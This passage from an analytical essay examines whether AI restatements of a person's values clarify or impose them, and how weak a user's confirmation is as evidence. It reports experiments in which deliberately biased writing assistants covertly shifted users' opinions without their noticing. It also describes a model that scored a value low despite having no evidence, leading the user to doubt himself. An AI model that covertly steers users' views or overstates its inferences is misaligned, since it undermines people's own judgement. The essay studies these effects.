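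Counsellors' reflections are closer to what the model does. Carl Rogers, who made reflective listening famous, aimed to follow his clients without directing them. In 1966 Charles Truax analysed recordings of one of Rogers's successful cases and found that Rogers responded more warmly to some kinds of statement than to others. Over time, the client made most of the favoured kinds more often. This was only one case, and clients may talk differently simply because they are getting better.

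In motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, the counsellor deliberately draws out and repeats what the client says in favour of change. In 2010 Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers tested this with 47 students concerned about their drinking. Within a single session, clinicians alternated between encouraging talk of change and analysing the student's drinking more neutrally. Students talked more about changing when the clinicians encouraged it.

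Glynn and Moyers measured what students said, not what they valued. A student with mixed feelings has real reasons to drink less, and a counsellor who draws them out isn't inventing them. But a model could easily draw out one side of a person's mixed feelings by accident. If it reflects only the daughter's worry about her father, she will probably say more about him, giving the model more material for a summary that puts him first. Someone who compared that summary with the transcript would find it faithful.

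### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

The best evidence on AI wording comes from writing assistants that researchers deliberately biased. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Whenever one of these participants paused, a suggestion appeared in grey after their text, and they could accept it word by word or ignore it.

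People who wrote with the favourable model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two models shifted people's survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which are small effects, and shifted what people wrote by about 0.5. If restatements work similarly, the text a person approves may change more than their values do.

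Few people noticed that the model's suggestions were unbalanced. Those whose own view it opposed had more reason to be on guard, and 30% of them noticed, compared with 10% of those it agreed with. But they were less likely to think it had influenced their argument (about 20%, compared with 34%).

Convenience explains some of the change in the writing, since people who finished quickly shifted more, but not all of it, since those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also shifted. Persuasive arguments may not be the whole explanation either. Jakesch and colleagues would have expected arguments to work gradually, but the posts differed from the first sentence on. The researchers suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. Similarly, the daughter might infer that she puts family first from having just agreed that she does.

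Models newer than GPT-3 have produced the same kind of shift. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments, with a combined 2,582 participants, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in 2026. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured it. The people who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Another group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, and their attitudes shifted less.

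In the other experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance so they could track how each person's changed. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of those who wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the attitudes of those who wrote without them did not. Most users called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

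These assistants argued for one side of a public question, which a model restating values is not normally instructed to do. The daughter also reads the restatement rather than writing alongside it, so she is more like the people who read the list. A restatement is also short, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites evidence that paragraph-length suggestions influence opinions more than shorter ones. So I expect a single restatement to have less effect than the writing assistants had.

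There is also reason to expect a larger effect, because the model presents its sentence as a description of her own view and asks her to accept it, while the writing assistants only offered text that people could ignore. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, because the experiments measured opinions on public issues and not what people value in their own lives. Still, given the experiments, it is unsafe to assume that the effect is zero or that she would notice it.

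### Telling clarification from imposition

The change is *clarification* if the restatement helped the daughter work out a view that her own concerns support, and *imposition* if she took the view mainly from the wording. Most real cases will be a mixture, and a view can be new to her without being imposed. Four tests can help tell clarification from imposition.

The most direct test is to find out whether another faithful summary would have led to the same place. A developer could randomly show people in her position one of two restatements:

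- "You'd hate to give up your job, but you couldn't live with your father being alone."
- "You're torn between your job and your father, and leaning towards him."

A month later, everyone would say which they would put first, without being shown either sentence again. Suppose 60% of those who read the first sentence chose their father, compared with 45% of those who read the second. Chance aside, at least 15 people in every 100 would have held a different view if they had read the other sentence. The figure is a minimum because people who moved in opposite directions would cancel out. The test measures how much a system imposes on its users in general, but it can't show whether the system imposed anything on the daughter, who can only read one sentence first.

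A developer can check whether an individual's view lasts after the conversation. A ranking that disappears within days was probably a product of the conversation, but a view that lasts may still have been imposed. In the Swedish experiments with altered answers, some of the shift toward the false answers remained after a week. An assistant that stores a restatement and keeps acting on it could preserve an imposed view for much longer. A person's actions are better evidence of her values than her repeated statements, though she can also fail to live up to a value she really has.

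The model can also tell the person how it arrived at the view and ask whether she still holds it. It could tell the daughter that it inferred the ranking from a single "but", and that its other draft described her as torn. If she then drops the ranking, that is a strong sign that the model imposed it. If she keeps it, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model clarified her values, because people in Williams-Ceci's experiment kept their shifted attitudes after learning of the bias.

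Finally, she can try to defend the view in her own words. Choice-blindness experiments found that people can argue fluently for opinions they never held, so a fluent defense doesn't show that the view is hers. Details the model couldn't have supplied are more useful, such as a particular evening, an exception, or something she has already given up. It is best to ask for these without showing her the restatement, since defending it may make her more attached to it.

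Two versions of the daughter's conversation show how the tests work. In one, the model repeats her first sentence and asks what worries her about her father being alone. She says it's the evenings. He has stopped cooking, and if a neighbour or her sister ate with him, she would keep her job and sleep well. The model writes, "You want someone with him in the evenings, and you want to keep your job." She had never thought of it that way. In the other version, the model writes, "You put family above career," and she says yes.

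| Test | "Someone with him in the evenings" | "You put family above career" |
|---|---|---|
| Another faithful wording | She would probably still have thought of the evenings | She would probably have agreed that she was torn |
| A month later | She has asked her sister to take Tuesdays | She repeats the phrase and has taken on more work |
| Learning how it arose | She says the question helped, and keeps the view | She says she only meant this year |
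| Her own words | She describes finding him eating cereal at nine at night | She says that family is family |

Her view about the evenings is a clear case of clarification, even though it is new and she wouldn't have reached it that day without the model. The ranking looks like an imposition, but the same sentence might pass all four tests for a different woman who had once left a job to nurse a relative and never regretted it. A reviewer who sees only the restatement and the confirmation can't tell which of the two women gave it.

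The results can also conflict. If the daughter turns down the promotion, arranges her life around her father and is glad of it, the ranking has become hers, however it began, but it would still be wrong to record that the model discovered it.

### Writing first, competing summaries and a second look

One remedy is to have the person write down what matters to her before she sees the model's version, but this doesn't make her immune to influence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. People may hold on to their values more firmly than to a quick judgement of faces.

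Writing first keeps a record of the person's original answer. If the daughter writes "I want Dad looked after and I don't want to lose my job", and later confirms "You put family above career", anyone can see that something changed and ask her about it. A drawback is that stating an opinion can commit a person to it. Jakesch and colleagues therefore chose not to ask for people's opinions before the task. They asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, but the assistant had already slightly influenced those answers. So there may be no neutral moment to ask. Still, if something has to influence the daughter's account of her values, her own sentence is better than the model's.

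The model could instead offer competing restatements. This makes it easier for her to disagree, keeps any one wording from dominating, and shows her that her words allow more than one reading. But the options also frame the question. If they all concern family and career, she may never mention the evenings. And if one model writes them all, they may share its habits. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that AI models tend towards particular word choices, tones and rhetorical patterns. If millions of people choose among one model's phrases, they could come to describe themselves in similar words. She therefore needs the option to write her own restatement, and it should probably come before the list.

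A check after a delay looks the most promising, provided the model asks her the question afresh, preferably about a concrete decision, and compares the two answers only afterwards. Showing her the old sentence first would repeat the influence the check is supposed to test. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so how long to wait is a guess, but a few weeks would at least let the mood of the first conversation pass.

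If the answers differ, the model shouldn't assume that the earlier one was imposed. The daughter's father may have taken in a lodger, or she may have tried for a month to live by the ranking and found that she couldn't. A useful record includes both answers with their dates, and her explanation of the difference if she wants to give one.

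## How much a yes proves

The daughter's yes to "You put family above career" is evidence of the sentence's accuracy only to the extent that people accept accurate restatements more often than inaccurate ones. If she would have said yes to nearly anything the model wrote, a developer learns almost nothing from her answer, even if she meant it.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

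odds of accuracy after a yes = odds before × P(yes | accurate) ÷ P(yes | inaccurate)

P(yes | accurate) is the chance that someone says yes to an accurate restatement, and P(yes | inaccurate) is the chance that they say yes to an inaccurate one. The *likelihood ratio* is the first divided by the second. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% confidence means odds of 4.

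Suppose a developer is 80% confident in a restatement before anyone checks it, and people accept 95% of accurate restatements. Nobody has measured either figure for values, so both are assumptions. The developer also needs to know how often people accept wrong restatements, and has to take that figure from experiments on something else. People accepted about 53% of the reversed moral opinions in Hall and colleagues' questionnaire and 91% of the swapped answers in Wu's experiment.

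At the lower rate, 80 of every 100 restatements are accurate, and people accept 76 of them. They also accept 10.6 of the 20 inaccurate ones. So about 88% of the accepted restatements (76 of 86.6) are accurate.

| | If people accept 53% of wrong restatements | If people accept 91% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 ÷ 0.53 = 1.79 | 0.95 ÷ 0.91 = 1.04 |
| Confidence after a yes | 88% | 81% |
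| Confidence after a no | 30% | 69% |
| Share of all restatements confirmed | 87% | 94% |

A yes raises the developer's confidence by eight percentage points in one case and one point in the other. A no changes it much more because, on these assumptions, people reject only 5% of accurate restatements. The effect of a no is sensitive to that figure. If people rejected 15%, a no in the first column would leave confidence at 56%.

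The bottom row shows why a confirmation rate is a risky way to judge a product. A company whose rate rose from 87% to 94% might conclude that its model had improved, when its users had only stopped reading the restatements. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that 89.1% of people in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial felt well represented.

Neither borrowed rate is likely to apply exactly to restatements of values. A model's errors are usually subtler than a complete reversal, but the daughter knows that a machine wrote the sentence. The 53% excludes people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Participants corrected 41.3% of the reversals immediately, so a system that stored their first reply would have recorded about 59% as accepted. The 91% is probably too high for someone reading about her own father.

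An average also hides differences between people. In Wu's experiment, 39 of the 50 annotators missed all four of their swaps, so the other 11 made all 18 detections. A yes from a more careful annotator is stronger evidence, but it looks the same in the records as anyone else's.

A yes can even count against a restatement. If people accept flattering but wrong sentences nine times in ten, and accurate but less pleasant ones seven times in ten, the likelihood ratio for a yes is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A yes then lowers the developer's confidence that the restatement is accurate from 80% to 76%.

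### Descriptions that fit everybody

People also say yes to statements that are true of them and of almost everyone else. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) recalled a night-club graphologist who offered to read his handwriting and argued that the method was scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer suggested that a blindfolded psychologist could get just as many confirmations.

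Forer demonstrated something similar on his own psychology class. Thirty-nine students filled in a form about themselves, including their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, which Forer had taken mostly from an astrology book sold at a news-stand. He ran the experiment on the day of a quiz so that he could seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious.

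The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Thirty-four of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.3. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

The class had shown the Barnum effect, even though most of the students were right about themselves. Thirty-eight of them accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and probably all 38 do criticise themselves now and then. Their mistake was to treat a true statement as a sign that the test had revealed something specific to them.

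A yes can be evidence that a restatement is accurate, and also that the model understood the person. If the model tells the daughter "Your family matters to you, but you also need something of your own", her yes may be good evidence that the sentence is accurate. But it's very poor evidence that the model understood her, because the model could have written the same sentence without reading anything she typed. Storing the sentence would give an assistant no information that distinguishes her from anyone else.

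Forer also asked the students to mark each statement true, false or uncertain. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average, but only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Their doubts about individual statements hardly affected their opinion of the test. One student accepted just five statements and still rated the test 4 out of 5. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than judgements of individual statements, which is a good reason to ask the daughter about each line of a restatement separately.

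*The Barnum Effect*, a Cal State Fullerton web page for psychology students, concludes that "self-validation is no validation". That is right about Forer's sketch but too strong as a general rule. A yes from the graphologist's clients would have been some evidence of accuracy if they had rejected readings written for other people, but nobody had offered them any.

### What decoys can measure

To work out how much a yes proves, a developer needs decoys, which are restatements planted to see whether people reject them. Without decoys, the developer can only count how often people say yes.

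Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, came close to repeating Forer's experiment with AI. They had 238 people play an investment game, then showed them invented predictions about their investing that supposedly came from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People found the AI's predictions about as valid as the personality test's and more valid than the astrological ones. The researchers' baseline estimate for a favourable AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7, and unfavourable predictions scored about 1.2 points lower. People who thought more analytically were no more sceptical. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) links these results to the Barnum effect.

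But everyone in that experiment received invented predictions. The results show that people readily accept made-up descriptions from an AI, especially pleasant ones, but not how much more readily they would accept real ones.

Two small student projects at Delft have the opposite gap, because they used real descriptions but no invented ones. In *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, Mendez (2023) showed 15 people the values that a program had calculated from their answers about healthy living, and used their corrections to measure its accuracy. The median was zero corrections. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*, Kastelein (2023) compared five interfaces from the same group of projects and found that the average number of corrections ranged from 0.80 to 5.33. The interface with the fewest corrections may have described people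 best, or people may have found its descriptions the most tedious to check.

Which decoy to use depends on which mistake a developer wants to catch.

| Decoy | What the daughter might see | What her yes would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's restatement | "You want work that lets you travel." | She accepts values she never mentioned |
| Generic | "You care about others but need time for yourself." | She accepts what fits almost anyone |
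| Opposite | "You put career above family." | She isn't reading, or has no settled ranking |
| Near miss | "You couldn't live with being away from your father." | She overlooks a lost condition |

Near misses are the most useful because they resemble the errors that models make. Opposites are the easiest to reject, so a developer who tested only those would underestimate how often people accept wrong restatements. Testing only other people's restatements would lead to an overestimate, because some of them will happen to be true. For example, the daughter may well want to travel.

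Once a developer has an acceptance rate for decoys, the confirmation rate becomes informative:

share of restatements that are accurate = (share confirmed − acceptance of wrong ones) ÷ (acceptance of accurate ones − acceptance of wrong ones)

Suppose users confirm 90% of restatements and would accept 95% of accurate ones. If they accept 53% of wrong ones, then 88% of the restatements are accurate. If they accept 80% of wrong ones, only 67% are accurate. The developer would have to measure the 95% as well, perhaps by showing people statements they had written about themselves a few weeks earlier.

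Decoys carry a risk, because people who accept a false statement about themselves may come to believe it, as some did in the Swedish experiments with altered political answers. It seems safer to test volunteers who know some restatements will be wrong, and never to store a decoy. These volunteers will probably read more carefully than ordinary users, so their acceptance rate will be lower.

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) used something like a decoy to test AI-written profiles of how people communicate, rather than what they value. A model built profiles of 20 colleagues from their meeting transcripts and chats. Each person then ranked three unlabelled replies to situations at work: one based on the model's profile, one based on their own questionnaire answers, and one generic. Overall, people preferred the reply based on the model's profile, though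 this varied a good deal between people and situations. If the researchers had shown only that reply and asked "Does this sound like you?", they couldn't have told how often people would also have said yes to a generic one.

### Twenty people and a chatbot called Day

Yun and colleagues' study is the most thorough test of this kind for values. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics from rodeos to burnout. They also filled in the PVQ-RR values questionnaire.

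In a long interview afterwards, each person read answers to five questions. One was about what the wealthy owe to others, and another was about whether community matters more than individual freedom. The participant had written the other three as questions they would use to vet a potential friend. For each question, a model wrote four answers in the first person, and the participant rated them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing what each was based on.

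| What the model based its answer on | Average "like me" score, rescaled to 0–100% |
|---|---|
| The person's chats with Day | 77% |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Randomly chosen values | 51% |
| The opposite of the person's views | 35% |

These percentages are rescaled ratings, with 1 as 0% and 6 as 100%. They don't mean that 77% of people accepted the chat-based answers. The random answers scored almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

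The 26-point gap between the chat-based and random answers is good evidence that people can tell a description of their own values from an arbitrary one. It doesn't give a likelihood ratio, because an average rating doesn't show how many people would have said yes. The researchers could get a rough one from the same data by counting how many people rated each kind of answer 4 or higher. The four-point gap between the chats and the questionnaire is too small to mean much with 20 people.

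Participants saw the four answers together, which probably made the chat-based one look better. A roughly right answer seems very good beside one that gets everything backwards. The daughter normally sees only one restatement, so she has nothing to compare it with.

In the blind comparison of value charts, 75% of participants preferred the chart from their own questionnaire to the model's. Some of the five people who chose the model's chart had good reasons. One realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that, as a Korean, she tended to pick middle answers, and that next time she might give more opinionated ones, as the model had.

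The model's ratings of single items were within one point of the person's own 63.6% of the time, but some of this apparent success resembles the Barnum effect. For "self-direction of thought", the value of forming one's own ideas, the model was within one point 74.6% of the time, but its weighted kappa was 0.01. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Probably nearly everyone in the group rated this value highly and the model gave everyone a high rating, so its ratings were usually close without distinguishing one person from another. Kappa was higher for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41), so the model's ratings of those values must have reflected some differences between individuals.

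The study has other limits. The participants were few and young, and the researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks. People rated style and content together, so an answer could lose marks for getting someone's slang wrong even if it described their values accurately. One participant objected that she would never use a particular Italian phrase. The standard for the charts and items was the questionnaire, which is also a self-report, so when the model's answers differed from it, nobody could be sure which was wrong.

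### The man who doubted his own answer

One questionnaire item describes a person who finds it important that their country is secure and stable. P6, a doctoral student, had rated it 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 on his behalf, explaining that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats. When P6 read the model's answer, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

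Yun and colleagues call P6's reaction a clear example of *automation bias*, giving a machine's output too much weight relative to one's own judgement or other evidence. But changing one's mind after reading a model's explanation can be justified, as it was for the woman who discovered that she had misread the questions. Whether P6 showed automation bias depends on how good the model's reason was.

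The model's explanation was weak. P6 sent Day only 70 messages, the fewest of anyone in the study, and people rarely bring up national security with a friendly chatbot. Someone who lives in a stable country may value stability a great deal and hardly ever think about it. The model also did poorly on this kind of item, with a weighted kappa of 0.08 for the value of a secure society. In the blind comparison, before he read any of the model's explanations, P6 had preferred his own chart, so the explanation, rather than the profile, seems to have persuaded him.

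Still, the model may have been right. P6 pointed out that people can answer surveys in ways that make them feel better, and he thought the model had elsewhere detected a wish to be rich that he was talking himself out of. The disagreement also depends on what a value is. If a value is something a person attends to when choosing, someone who never thinks about national security may not hold it as a value, even if he agrees that it is important. On the questionnaire's broader definition, P6's 5 could be correct. P6 could have found out more by considering a choice, such as whether he would vote for a party that promised stability even if that meant less of something else he cares about.

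Other participants resisted the model. It rated one man low on wealth partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch, and he laughed at this. Another had rated caring for nature 5, but the model gave her a 2. She replied that she cared a lot but wasn't doing much about it. She took the model's evidence seriously without giving up her own view, which is probably the best way to respond.

The fault in P6's case is easy to fix. A model that finds nothing about a subject should report that instead of giving a low score. Shang and colleagues' system has the same fault by design, because it rates a behaviour as absent by default when it finds no evidence of it. For P6, "You haven't mentioned this, so I can't tell" would have been more accurate than a 2, and he would have had no reason to doubt himself.

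A developer may not notice when a model sways people like this. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI that used information about people's situations changed their decisions. The researchers detected no effect on seven of eight measures of how people saw the AI, including trust and the quality of its answers. People did report feeling more influenced, so asking about influence directly may work better than asking about trust. The experiment concerned decisions rather than values, but a description of someone's values is also highly personal context.

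### Asking again and asking other people

A developer can also test a restatement without asking the person to approve it. The simplest way is to repeat the interview later and see whether the same values come out. People aren't perfectly consistent, so a description that matched everything a person said the first time would match some answers she wouldn't give again. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave them a long survey. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again and repeated about 81% of their answers.

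If the daughter's later answers agree with the stored restatement, that agreement can be stronger evidence than her yes. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh interview supports 85% of accurate restatements and 30% of inaccurate ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. If her yes had already raised the developer's confidence to 88%, a matching interview would raise it to about 95%, and a conflicting one would lower it to about 61%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors are independent, so the interviewer mustn't show her the old sentence first.

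Asking again won't reveal a mistake she makes every time. If embarrassment always leads her to tell interviewers that money isn't the point, her answers will be consistent but wrong. It's also better to repeat the question than to ask whether she agreed the first time, since she may misremember her answer. Three weeks after Forer's experiment, when the students knew about the trick, eight of the 32 present remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they had, and none remembered giving a higher one.

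People who know the daughter could notice what she leaves out. Her sister would know if they had grown up short of money, and a colleague would know how often she stays late. In 2010 the psychologist Simine Vazire reported that people judge their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends do, while friends are better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Values are more like anxiety, since much of what matters to a person is hidden from others. So someone who knows her can probably tell us more about how she behaves than about why.

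Informants also have interests that can affect their answers. The sister who calls the daughter dramatic might be glad to confirm that the daughter puts family first, if that means she will look after their father. Asking the sister what she has seen would be better than showing her the restatement, because her yes would have to be tested with decoys just as the daughter's does. The daughter should also agree beforehand to her sister being asked, since most people who tell a chatbot about a bad week don't expect it to question their relatives.

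### Predicting what someone will do next

A restatement that captures something about a person should help predict choices it wasn't based on. Park and colleagues gave a language model each participant's interview and had it answer a survey as that person. The model matched the participants' original answers about 85% as well as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later. When the experiment was done two years ago, people were impressed by how much a two-hour interview contained.

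More recent work tries to predict what people will write. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to reply to news, blog posts and personal dilemmas as particular users would. The model infers the user's beliefs, goals, emotions and values, among other things, before it writes a reply. The researchers tested it on later material it hadn't seen, using another model to judge how well its replies matched the real ones. The average score was only about 13%, compared with about 10% for the best alternative. Larger models might do better, but predicting what an individual will say about something new is evidently very hard.

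The researchers also ran a live test in which 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with simulated replies. About 56% rated HumanLM's reply "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. These ratings are still a kind of yes, but they are better evidence than usual because people had committed to an answer before they saw the model's and could compare the two.

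A developer could test the daughter's restatement in a similar way. She would decide what to do in 20 new dilemmas. One copy of a model would predict her decisions from her restatement, and another copy from a restatement written for somebody else. If hers led to 15 correct predictions and the stranger's to 14, hers would contain very little about her, even if she had confirmed it enthusiastically. The comparison matters because some choices are easy to predict for anyone. If four in five people would cancel a work dinner to take a parent to hospital, a model can be right 80% of the time knowing nothing about the person.

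Poor predictions don't prove the restatement is wrong. Shang and colleagues cite tests in which models often failed to behave consistently with the personality they had been given. A model might have an accurate description of the daughter and apply it badly. A developer could check for this by asking someone who has never met her to make predictions from the same description.

Good predictions don't prove that a restatement is right either. Forer pointed out that people can reach the same prediction from premises that contradict each other. "She'll turn down the promotion" follows from "You put family above career" and from "You're afraid of failing in a bigger job." Finding out which is true requires a case where they lead to different predictions, such as a promotion she could accept without moving away from her father.

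### Why behaviour is an imperfect standard

Actions have many causes, so they are an imperfect test of what a person values. Wu and colleagues give the example of someone who values honesty but tells a child that Santa Claus is real. That person may be putting the child's pleasure first on this occasion, or may not count the story as a lie. A system that learned only from behaviour might wrongly lower its estimate of how much that person values honesty.

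Circumstances also limit what people can do. The daughter may put her father in a home because she can't lift him, and stay in her job because she needs the salary to pay for his care. Someone who recorded only the two decisions would conclude that she had chosen her career over her father.

People also fail to act on what they care about, and sometimes that's why they want help. The woman who said she cared about nature but did little for it could have meant that she wanted to do more. An assistant that inferred her values from her actions would stop suggesting ways to do that, making her even less likely to become the person she described.

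On the other hand, people can use "I care but I don't act on it" to excuse anything. If the daughter says for ten years that her father comes first, could easily visit him, and never does, she becomes hard to believe. Her actions are stronger evidence of her values when she had a real choice, when acting on the value would have required a sacrifice she could manage, and when she knew what was at stake. Ten years of not visiting on free Sundays meets most of these conditions, while a single evening at the office meets few.
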